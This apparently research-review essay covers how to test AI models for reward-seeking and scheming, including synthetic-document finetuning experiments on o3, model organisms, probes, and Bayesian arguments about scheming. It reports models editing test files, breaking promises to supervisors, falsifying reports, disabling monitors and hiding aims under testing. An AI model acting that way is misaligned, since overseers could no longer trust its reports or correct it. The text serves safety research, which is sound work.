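If Var(T) is 1 and Var(B) is 3, three quarters of the improvement on the benchmark is bias. The developers might check the result with a different model from the same family. If the two graders' biases have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the new score rises at the rate 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. That is 85% of the original rate of 4, which looks like strong confirmation. A grader whose bias is uncorrelated with the original's would show an improvement of only 1.

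A better check would define the property by what the agent does, such as whether it leaves the tests intact and reports when its code fails them. A script can compare the test file before and after each run, and people can read the agent's final message. The tasks should include cases that the training grader gets wrong. If the agent changes the test for 30 February and then reports success, the grader may award 90 points, but the script will detect the change. An agent that had learned only to score well with the grader would make more such edits wherever the grader rewards them. If edits and false reports became rarer instead, the developers would have evidence of honesty in coding tasks, and that evidence wouldn't depend on the grader's scores.

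### Questionnaires for AI agents

Many safety tests depend on what a model says it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that briefly describe a situation to a language model and ask it to judge or choose an action. In one example, the model is babysitting and can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. The paper argues that such tests lack construct validity as measures of how AI agents will behave.

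To infer an agent's behaviour from these answers, one has to assume that they carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies an agent with information and turns its output into actions. One also has to assume that the agent's behaviour in the situations tested carries over to the others it will meet. The paper concentrates on the first assumption and finds that the model inside a scaffold differs from the model without one in its inputs, possible outputs, interaction with an environment and internal processing.

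The inputs in a questionnaire differ from those a deployed agent would receive. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. A deployed agent would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival laboratory and a cheerful email about an upgrade, all mixed together. It would have to work out that the email meant its own replacement and that it could copy itself. To answer the questionnaire correctly, a model must also be able to predict its own behaviour and be inclined to report it truthfully.

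Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think alignment training has the same structural problem, since it too may shape a model's responses without shaping what an agent does. They acknowledge that their reasons and evidence are preliminary and that this is an open empirical question. Their criticism does not apply to some uses of questionnaires, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.

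Researchers could settle the question for a given questionnaire by comparing answers with later behaviour, as Bandura did for ratings of efficacy. Consistency among the answers would be weaker evidence, because the wording of the questions alone predicts much of how people answer some surveys. A language model, which learned from text, may be even more inclined to give answers that are consistent in meaning.

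### A review of the evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied ideas about validity to 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control. They asked three things about each study:

- Construct validity: does it measure the property, agree with other measures of it and distinguish it from other properties?
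- Content validity: does it cover all the important aspects of the property?
- External validity: would the result hold for other models and in realistic conditions?

Three of the researchers independently rated each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each of these, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" rating made the evidence speculative. If the ratings were mostly cautionary, the researchers classed the property as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the result supported it. If they were mostly reasonable, they classed it as highly plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property.

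| Property | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but models may be matching patterns in artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but rates are low |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The soundest study is negative, and memorised facts could explain the positive ones |
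| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow settings or both |

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, of limited quality, not that it is unlikely. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their review does not cover METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

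The judgments change with the scoring. Stricter scoring makes situational awareness highly implausible, and more generous scoring could make it weakly plausible. The label "speculative" also doesn't distinguish a positive result in an artificial setting from a lack of evidence, since it can apply to both. The raters scored separately, but their agreement is less independent than it looks because they had partly shared access to lists of possible faults that AI models had drawn up.

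Uuk and colleagues say that nobody can validate their rules for combining scores, because there is no independent standard of how plausible loss of control is. Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for this situation, and a similar method is available here. The rules would gain support if properties rated plausible on early evidence appeared in later, more realistic studies more often than properties rated implausible.

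No study in the review had high external validity. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve it, since a realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape. Under their rules, a study can still receive a strong verdict if it has reasonable ratings on two of the three kinds of validity and the third is not rated insufficient. One study, the negative one on situational awareness, met this standard.

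## Testing reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking as only weakly plausible, partly because the models in their review hacked at low rates. But a low rate is little evidence against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker behaves just like a model with the intended goals whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training cannot remove a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly, because it earns full reward. More varied tasks would expose a cruder shortcut, such as running right in CoinRun, but a model that predicts what each new grader rewards will do well on new tasks too.

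A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is seeking reward. A late checkpoint of o3 was asked for a random odd number. Its reasoning mentioned a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

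In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a study that looks for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as having a mechanistic part, that the model represents its grader, and a dispositional part, that the model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about what the grader rewards did. Their experiments test only the dispositional part. A "grader" can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor that watches a deployed model. The definition applies to a model on a particular kind of task, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats, and a result from coding tasks cannot refute a claim about conversations.

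### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To change a model's beliefs, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that all treat a false claim as fact. Researchers then train the model under study on these documents, much as developers train a new model on text from the web.

Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each model on text in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. (Both build a list in Python, a comprehension in one line and a for-loop by adding items one by one.) They trained a second copy on text with these preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks, with no reminder of either preference, and the researchers counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

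They repeated this with two other choices of style, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to favour one option except to please somebody. Besides the grader and OpenAI's leadership, the documents covered users' preferences and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. Each claim had about 4,600 documents, matched in total length across authorities. The documents described what an authority rewards but never showed an AI responding to it, because a model might simply have copied that response.

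The first design, in which each model read about only one authority, failed because of belief transfer. Even a perfect technique for editing beliefs might not have prevented this, because a model that wants to please users could reasonably infer that users like what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, adds the simpler possibility that reading thousands of documents about comprehensions just brings comprehensions to mind. Contrasting two authorities deals with both problems, because each copy of the model reads as much in favour of loops as of comprehensions, and its documents state outright that the other authority disagrees with the grader.

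### The gap in log-odds

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which a copy uses feature f after learning that the grader G prefers f and another authority D prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The researchers use log-odds instead of a plain difference between rates because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. Rises from 50% to 73% and from 95% to 98% are both increases of about 1 in log-odds. To avoid infinite values, they set the rate of a feature that appears in k of n runs to (k + 1)/(n + 2).

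The formula also applies to a choice that matters more than punctuation. In one test, a coding agent cannot finish its task without a file-editing tool. To get the administrator rights that the tool requires, it has to promise a supervisor never to use it. For this test the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. A late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%. With breaking the promise as f, the gaps are

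Late: ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2
Early: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) ≈ −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75

Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In a second test, the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Swapping the beliefs again made a small difference early in training and a large one late in training.

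The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. One would expect this pattern from a model that already believed its grader rewards finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than it had before reading them. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest, regardless of what the text said about the grader.

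A simple model shows what a gap of zero would mean. Suppose that believing the grader wants f adds an amount g to the log-odds of f, and believing that it wants the opposite subtracts g. Let d be the corresponding amount for the other authority. If the model's log-odds would otherwise be b, one copy has log-odds b + g − d and the other has b − g + d, so

Δ_f = 2(g − d)

The gap is zero whenever g equals d, which happens when neither authority influences the model, but also when both influence it strongly and equally. A gap of zero is therefore evidence against the grader having more influence than the other authority, but not against reward-seeking, which the study defines as beliefs about the grader affecting the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative influence, and that an authority they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its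 models, might have more influence than the grader.

The simple model also implies that the gap between grader and leadership should equal the gap between grader and users plus the gap between users and leadership, because it treats each authority as having a fixed weight for the AI. If the measured gaps did not add up this way, the fixed-weight assumption would be wrong.

### Three models with known aims

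Nobody knows in advance what o3 aims at, so a measurement on o3 cannot show whether the method works. The researchers therefore built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They put gpt-oss-120b in a simulated workplace where documents described the conflicting wishes of users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, told it whose wishes to follow, and kept the runs in which it obeyed. They then removed the instruction, had a model rewrite the reasoning so that pleasing the chosen authority looked like gpt-oss-120b's own aim, and trained gpt-oss-120b on the edited runs.

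| Authority the organism should please | Says it aims to please this authority | Acts for this authority in new workplace scenarios | Coding tests on which it favours this authority over its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% | All four |
| Users | 82% | 72% | One of four (slightly favours the grader on the others) |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% | All four |

The coding tests ranged from short Python exercises to tasks that required tools. On the short exercises, the method identified every organism's aim. For example, the grader-pleasing organism used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favored them and users favored loops than when these preferences were reversed.

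On the other three tests, the user-pleasing organism's average gap against the grader had the wrong sign. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, whose training had to overcome two tendencies. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI trains its models to put company policy above users' requests. They add that this organism had learned its aim least well, and that the gap moved towards users as they added training data.

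These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The user-pleasing organism was the least consistent when asked directly about its aims. But in the new workplace scenarios it acted for its authority at least as often as the others did, although the differences mean little with only 54 runs each. The original model's lean towards the grader was measured with the same method that is being questioned, so it isn't independent evidence that the method was right about the organism.

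The change in the gap from the original model is better evidence than the gap itself. Training gpt-oss-120b to please users moved its gap towards users on all four tests. On the three harder tests, however, the gap was still slightly negative, which on its own would suggest that the trained model cared slightly more about graders. This gives more reason to trust the method for comparing two versions of one model than for producing a single figure for a previously unmeasured model.

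### The trend during o3's training

The researchers then compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding tasks. Ten of these put the model in an awkward position, for instance by giving it the chance to disable a monitor or sabotage its successor, but they scored only the style of its code.

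Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Højmark and colleagues put the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each of these pairs. The pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, though for users against EU law the probability of an increase was still 0.98. If training had only made o3 better at following any preference it had read about, there would have been no reason to expect larger changes in the pairs with the grader.

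The trend was much less regular on individual tasks. It was clear on the short Python exercises and the promise-breaking task, but on ordinary programming exercises that o3 worked through as an agent, the probability of an increase was between 0.60 and 0.81. On a task built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The researchers do not know why.

The probability of 1.000 also accounts only for chance variation in what a finetuned copy writes. Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy, and another copy trained on different documents might behave differently. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on one pair of beliefs, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents. More importantly, the trend comes from one training run of one model.

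### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research ran another test with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had trained both models on programming tasks where a solution earned reward if it passed the unit tests. Both learned to change the test files, as the coding agent did with its test for 30 February.

Learning that the grader likes comprehensions affected the models trained to hack more than it affected the original models. If they hacked only from habit, without any belief about graders, it should have affected them no more. On the short Python exercises, the average gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned changing test files, so a narrow habit of editing tests does not explain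 the increase. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's earlier impression that it had taken to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5.

The result supports the claim that training a model to hack can make it more reward-seeking in general. It is weaker evidence that the method works, because nobody knew beforehand whether the hackers were reward-seekers. If the gaps had not grown, the researchers could have concluded either that the method had missed the models' reward-seeking or that the models hacked from habit.

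### Rival explanations

After reading about a grader's preferences, late o3 checkpoints mention them in their reasoning more often than early checkpoints do. A model cannot act on a preference it fails to recall, but every checkpoint remembered the preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. This suggests that any difference lay in whether the preferences came to mind during a task, not in whether the checkpoints could recall them.

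Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only runs in which the reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The gap had still grown, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. But on each of the ten tasks with an awkward choice, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs passed this filter, and several tasks had none, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual set of runs.

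The recall data suggest another explanation. When o3 mentioned what it had read, it almost always cited the grader's preference and hardly ever the other authority's. Perhaps reinforcement learning made facts about graders easier to recall, and the model then acted on whichever preference it recalled. This would still be reward-seeking by the study's definition, because behaviour would depend on beliefs about the grader, but it would be less worrying than a model that remembers what its developers want and goes against them. The more worrying kind appears in at least one promise-breaking transcript, where o3 recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and broke its promise. The researchers say they chose their transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts cannot show how common such reasoning is.

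Several other explanations have less support. Late checkpoints reason at greater length, but the gap also grew among runs of similar length. It also grew when the researchers measured it as a plain difference between rates, so using logarithms did not cause the growth. One reader of the study suspected that o3 might have come to find it less believable that OpenAI's leadership has views on quotation marks. Late checkpoints rated the documents as slightly less realistic than early ones did, but the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how far it has absorbed a claim.

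The experiments have not yet tested whether training on code made o3 more likely to follow anything associated with code, including graders. A direct test would use tasks where the grader conflicts with PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code. If o3 followed the style guide as often as the grader, that would suggest it follows whatever is associated with programming. The ten tasks with an awkward choice are a poor substitute for this test because they also required o3 to write code.

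Readers also suggested where the tendency might come from. Pretraining may supply ideas about tests and examiners, which reinforcement learning strengthens whenever they help to earn reward. Or o3 may have learned from text that AI assistants try to maximise reward, and act accordingly, a possibility that Turner also takes seriously. Both explanations are compatible with o3 being a reward-seeker. Developers could test them by removing the relevant text from pretraining and measuring the gap again. One reader expected models that have had safety training to give more weight to OpenAI's leadership relative to the grader. Developers could test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after safety training.

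### Whether a null result could refute the claim

If someone applied the method to a new model and found no gap, Højmark and colleagues say it would be unclear whether the model does not seek reward or the finetuning was poorly set up. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. In early attempts, models could state the new facts when asked but often failed to use them in tasks.

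Finding a clear gap can therefore be stronger evidence for reward-seeking than finding none is against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untried set-up shows a clear gap in 60% of reward-seeking models and 10% of others. Finding a gap multiplies the odds that a model is a reward-seeker by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while finding none multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the set-up were known to detect 95% of reward-seekers, finding no gap would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, and would be stronger evidence than finding one.

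Researchers can check the set-up by training a copy of the same new model to please graders, then measuring it with the same documents and tasks. If the copy shows a large gap and the original shows none, a poor set-up is an unlikely explanation. Kimi K2.5 is a partial example. Its average gap of 2 points on the short exercises would be hard to interpret alone, especially since the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little influence on a Chinese company's model. But the version trained to hack reached 15 points with the same documents, so the set-up could detect at least some difference. On the promise-breaking task, both versions almost never used the error-handling style in question, and only about 1% of those runs mentioned the preferences the models had learned, so no conclusion can be drawn from the absence of a gap there.

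Asking a model is also not enough to check that it has absorbed the documents. The organism trained to please OpenAI's leadership almost always recalled what the leadership preferred, but it recalled what EU law favored only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about EU law, it recalled this 100% of the time. In some of the wrong answers, the organism correctly recalled what EU law favored, then gave the leadership's preference because it thought the leadership would like that. A model's answers about its beliefs can therefore depend on the disposition the researchers are trying to measure.

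Claims about change are easier to refute, because a fault that affects every checkpoint equally cannot produce a trend. The researchers predicted that reinforcement learning would increase reward-seeking, and the gap could have stayed flat or fallen. But a simpler version of the test, in which the prompt stated what each authority preferred, gave a result that does not fit the prediction. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently shift more. When the preferences appeared in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

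Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompts are at fault, because a capable model recognises a stated conflict as a test. Some evidence supports this. Reasoning about being tested or overseen increased between the two checkpoints, and the late checkpoint was worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its gaps whatever it cared about. But o3 rarely recognised the test explicitly and then chose against the grader. The researchers also added a phrase that reliably made models think about what a task was testing to prompts that stated the conflict in the user's message. If thinking about the test hides reward-seeking in o3, the gaps in favour of the grader should have shrunk, but they grew at both checkpoints. At the late checkpoint, for example, the gap between grader and users rose from 66 to 73 points. The phrase did lower the gaps for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model,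 from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5.

The researchers also argue that the prompts must be misleading because reward-seeking probably increases with reinforcement learning. But that increase is the hypothesis being tested, so it should not be used to choose between the methods. Their better argument is that finetuning puts no conflicting information in the prompt. Because the two methods disagree, the trend still deserves less confidence than the finetuning results alone would justify. Someone repeating the study could avoid this problem by stating in advance which method's results will count and what size of change would contradict the prediction.

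Finetuning produces a new model and may have hidden effects, so the researchers have to assume that only the intended beliefs have changed. After contrastive finetuning, the three organisms acted for their authorities in only 37–46% of the workplace scenarios, down from about 70%, although they still favoured those authorities over the others. Models may also come to detect planted beliefs. In a scan of about 80,000 runs, the researchers found only one that raised the possibility that the planted information was a red herring, but they could detect only doubts that were put into words. One researcher has said that he does not expect false documents to work indefinitely on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that today's models could probably be trained to spot them.

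Finally, most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues found that models do not always recall planted beliefs during a task, and they suspect that recall is worse in complex settings. Null results may therefore be hardest to interpret in the long, open-ended work where reward-seeking would matter most.

### Biases held out of training

Another way to tell a general aim from a set of habits is to train a model on some cases and test it on others. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used synthetic documents to teach a model about biases in reward models, meaning features that supposedly raise an answer's score whether or not they improve it. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that they had held out of this training.

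If training had given the model only a separate habit for each bias, the model would have had no habit for the held-out biases. This test resembles the one run by Meehl's Martian, who used one response to establish that seeds were a reinforcer, then predicted their effect on other responses. The test also avoids a weakness of looking only at trained behaviour, which will match what training rewarded if training worked at all.

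The result shows that a model can generalise from exploiting some of the features a grader is said to reward to exploiting the rest. Because the researchers set out to create this tendency, the result is not evidence that ordinary training does so. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to produce whatever features the documents described, whether or not they were rewarded. A contrast like the one in the later study could test this by having a second copy of the model read that reward models penalise the held-out features. If the second copy used those features as often as the first did, the simpler explanation would be right, and if it avoided them, beliefs about reward would be guiding its behaviour.

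### Evidence from inside the model

None of these experiments shows that a model represents its grader internally. Some evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The sample included episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

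Anthropic used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a particular kind of information in a model's activations, to show that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between training environments that are easier and harder to exploit. This distinction grew during training. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Anthropic also steered the model, altering its activations to weaken its representation of a grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Unchanged behaviour would have been evidence against the claim that this representation guides what the model does.

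The changes were modest. Anthropic's system card describes them as mainly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and reports no striking increase in misaligned behaviour. Most of the time the model seemed only to believe that something would grade its work, and it appeared to act to satisfy the grader only in some cases. Making the training environments look more like real use also changed some of these habits but reduced awareness of the grader only a little, so the habits must have other causes too.

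Højmark and colleagues treat Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, which is different from reward-seeking because a model may know that it is being graded and still do what its developers want. The steering results also show that the representation affects behaviour, but not that the effect depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

Null results are ambiguous here too. Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations down into recognisable features, and found nothing. It suspected that the autoencoders lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate, in either case probably because grader awareness is a complex concept built from simpler ones.

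Researchers could combine the two approaches by steering both copies of a model from the belief experiment. If the model sides with the grader because it represents the grader and acts on that representation, weakening the representation should shrink the gap between the copies. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the gap shrank only because the intervention made the model less coherent. If the gap stayed the same, either the beliefs influence behaviour by some other route or the researchers steered against the wrong representation. A grader-pleasing organism would help distinguish these two explanations, because the researchers would have built in its dependence on the grader themselves.

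## Hidden aims that predict good behaviour under testing

Changing what a reward-seeker believes about its grader should change what it does. A schemer is harder to expose, because it has the same reason to behave well on any test it recognises as it had in training. Asking it about its aims doesn't help, since a schemer and a model with good aims would both deny scheming. Researchers need to find observations that are more likely if the model is a schemer than if it isn't.

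### How much a passed test shows

Bayes's rule gives the probability that a model is a schemer after it passes a test:

P(schemer | pass) = P(pass | schemer) · P(schemer) / P(pass)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of models like this one are schemers, that schemers pass the test 98% of the time and that aligned models pass it 99% of the time. Then

P(schemer | pass) = 0.98 × 0.10 / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.098/0.989 ≈ 9.9%

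The developers have learned almost nothing. Repeating the test hardly helps, because even if the results were independent, it would take about 68 passes to halve the odds of scheming. The results would not be independent, because a schemer that behaves well on one test in order to be released will behave well on the next for the same reason.

A useful test must give positive results at very different rates for the two kinds of model. Suppose another test is positive for 80% of schemers and 10% of aligned models (again, invented figures). A positive result raises the probability of scheming from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or 47%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%. Even after a positive result, the model is slightly more likely to be aligned, because aligned models were nine times as common to begin with.

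The same rule applies to evidence from inside a model. The blogger Guive points out in *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* that if finding thoughts about seizing power would be evidence of scheming, failing to find them must be some evidence against it. That evidence may be very weak, since today's tools could easily miss such thoughts.

### The charge against theories of AI risk

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this difficulty as an objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have aims alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

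Barnett and colleagues ask that predictions about a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, follow from a theory supported by evidence. They do not ask for evidence from such an AI, since none exists. They call a theory of how AIs learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models and have since declared each new finding compatible with what they always believed.

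Barnett and colleagues also argue that present evidence counts against such hidden aims. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers repeatedly trained these AIs to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that, similarly, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

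These two objections seem to conflict, because if the theory predicts nothing about current AIs, their good behaviour can't count against it. They make more sense as a complaint about how people defend the theory: on its most natural reading it made a prediction that failed, and its defenders then denied that it had ever implied this.

By Bayes's rule, the cookies in the example barely change the probability of a poisoning, which starts close to zero because people have long experience of coworkers. An AI's good behaviour likewise barely changes the probability of scheming, but nobody has comparable experience of very capable AIs, so the starting probability has to come from disputed arguments about training. The example shows that the scheming hypothesis needs support from something other than the behaviour it was built to fit, but not that scheming is as improbable as a poisoning.

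### Replies to the charge

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers Mechanize Work's essay passage by passage. S.K. argues that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that tried would gain nothing, and we should expect to see no plots even if AIs have alien aims. S.K. also argues that the theory applies to current systems. It holds that training instils proxies, aims that merely correlate with what developers want. Examples include the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI's specification for its models forbids, and that model's fascination with spirals.

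The point about weak AIs is reasonable, but it also means that no good behaviour by a weak AI can count against the theory, which was the critics' complaint. The claim about proxies is substantive, but flattery doesn't support one side over the other, because Barnett and colleagues also consider sycophancy and reward hacking plausible risks. The spirals are more promising as evidence, since few people share the fascination. They would be stronger evidence if someone had said beforehand which behaviours would count as alien. Without such a criterion, Yudkowsky and Soares can cite an AI's cheating and antisemitic outbursts as signs of alien drives, and their critics can answer that people cheat and hate too.

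S.K. responds to the complaint about reinterpreting predictions by saying that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give an AI. That may be true, but it does not identify anything that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in advance.

Another reply, from an earlier exchange about the same charge, is that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. People who feared a catastrophe predicted that AIs would become general agents, which contradicted the view that AIs would be a collection of specialised tools. Someone who expects the same agents but no catastrophe makes the same predictions for now, so evidence can't yet decide between these two views, and the charge applies equally to both. An opponent answered by comparing the theories that the sky is green, that it isn't, and that it could be either, and argued that the last is unfalsifiable whatever its rivals are.

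A theory that allows any outcome must divide its probability among them. Suppose one theory gives a 95% chance that the next model will behave well in some new situation, while another gives 50% because it allows either result. Each good result multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.9, and five independent good results multiply them by about 25. Defenders of the second theory can avoid this by saying that it also predicts good behaviour for now. But then they can't cite current misbehaviour as confirmation, because if misbehaviour in some situation is evidence for a theory, good behaviour in that situation must be at least slight evidence against it.

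Critics have also compared the theory with an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid impact, which can be checked early because the astronomer can also predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky on the nights before. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable, so its absence now would prove nothing. This is possible, and a claim nobody can check may still be true. But it is harder to see how anyone could be 99% confident of such a claim, as some in this debate are, without a theory detailed enough to predict something that can be checked sooner.

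### Three claims about scheming

People on both sides often move between claims that differ a good deal in how far anyone can test them.

A verified escape attempt would be strong evidence that a particular model schemes, but good behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't. Guive's definition of scheming, adapted from Carlsmith's, makes scheming even harder to rule out because, as he acknowledges, it covers AIs that would scheme only in circumstances too rare ever to matter. No practical test could show that a model is not a schemer of that kind.

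"Training of this kind produces schemers" is easier to refute if its defenders state a rate. Suppose they say that half of all such training runs produce schemers. Researchers train ten models separately and give each the test that detects 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 10% of aligned models. All ten results are negative. If the claim is true, each negative had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If no run produces schemers, each had a probability of 0.9. The ten results together favour the absence of schemers by

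(0.9/0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 138 to 1

A single negative result would have favoured it by only 1.6 to 1. The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent. If every schemer had learned from the same training text to distrust the test, they would all pass, and ten results would provide little more evidence than one.

The claim is much harder to refute if it doesn't state a rate. Guive uses "the scheming theory" to mean that at least some AIs that people actually develop will be schemers. One confirmed case would establish this, but no number of harmless AIs could refute it. He improves on it by giving a 10% chance that the next large increase in the scale of language models will produce schemers. A single forecast of this kind can't be refuted either, but a long series of them could turn out to be badly wrong.

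The claim that future systems will scheme is about AIs that nobody can examine yet. Evidence for it has to rest on a further claim about how AIs change as they become more capable, which researchers can test on a series of existing models.

### Revisions that add predictions and revisions that only protect

Defenders of any theory revise it when a prediction fails, and Duhem showed that they are sometimes right to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. He judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Supporters of a programme keep a hard core of central claims and change the auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate what people already know.

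By this standard, proposing Neptune was progressive. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but a new prediction only gives a revised theory a fair test, which the theory may fail.

Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky all argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose that researchers convince several capable models that deletion is imminent, and none resists. Someone could defend the theory by saying that the models are scheming and hiding their aims, but that alone predicts nothing new. If the defender says instead that AIs resist only when they expect to succeed, the theory makes a new prediction, that the same model will resist more often as its apparent chance of success rises.

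In one exchange, a defender of the scheming hypothesis expected some AIs to resist shutdown openly and others to keep quiet, with open resistance disappearing as AIs get better at modelling people. A critic asked whether this was a prediction or a way of allowing for any result. The predicted trend does rule out some results, though the defender agreed that safety training would affect it too. Researchers could test it by giving the same safety training to models of different capability. If the more capable models resisted just as openly, the prediction would have failed. If they showed less open resistance, the result would be ambiguous, because more capable models may also be better at learning what their developers want.

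Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so his standard can't require anyone to abandon a theory. It does specify what defenders must do after each revision.

### A credible threat of deletion

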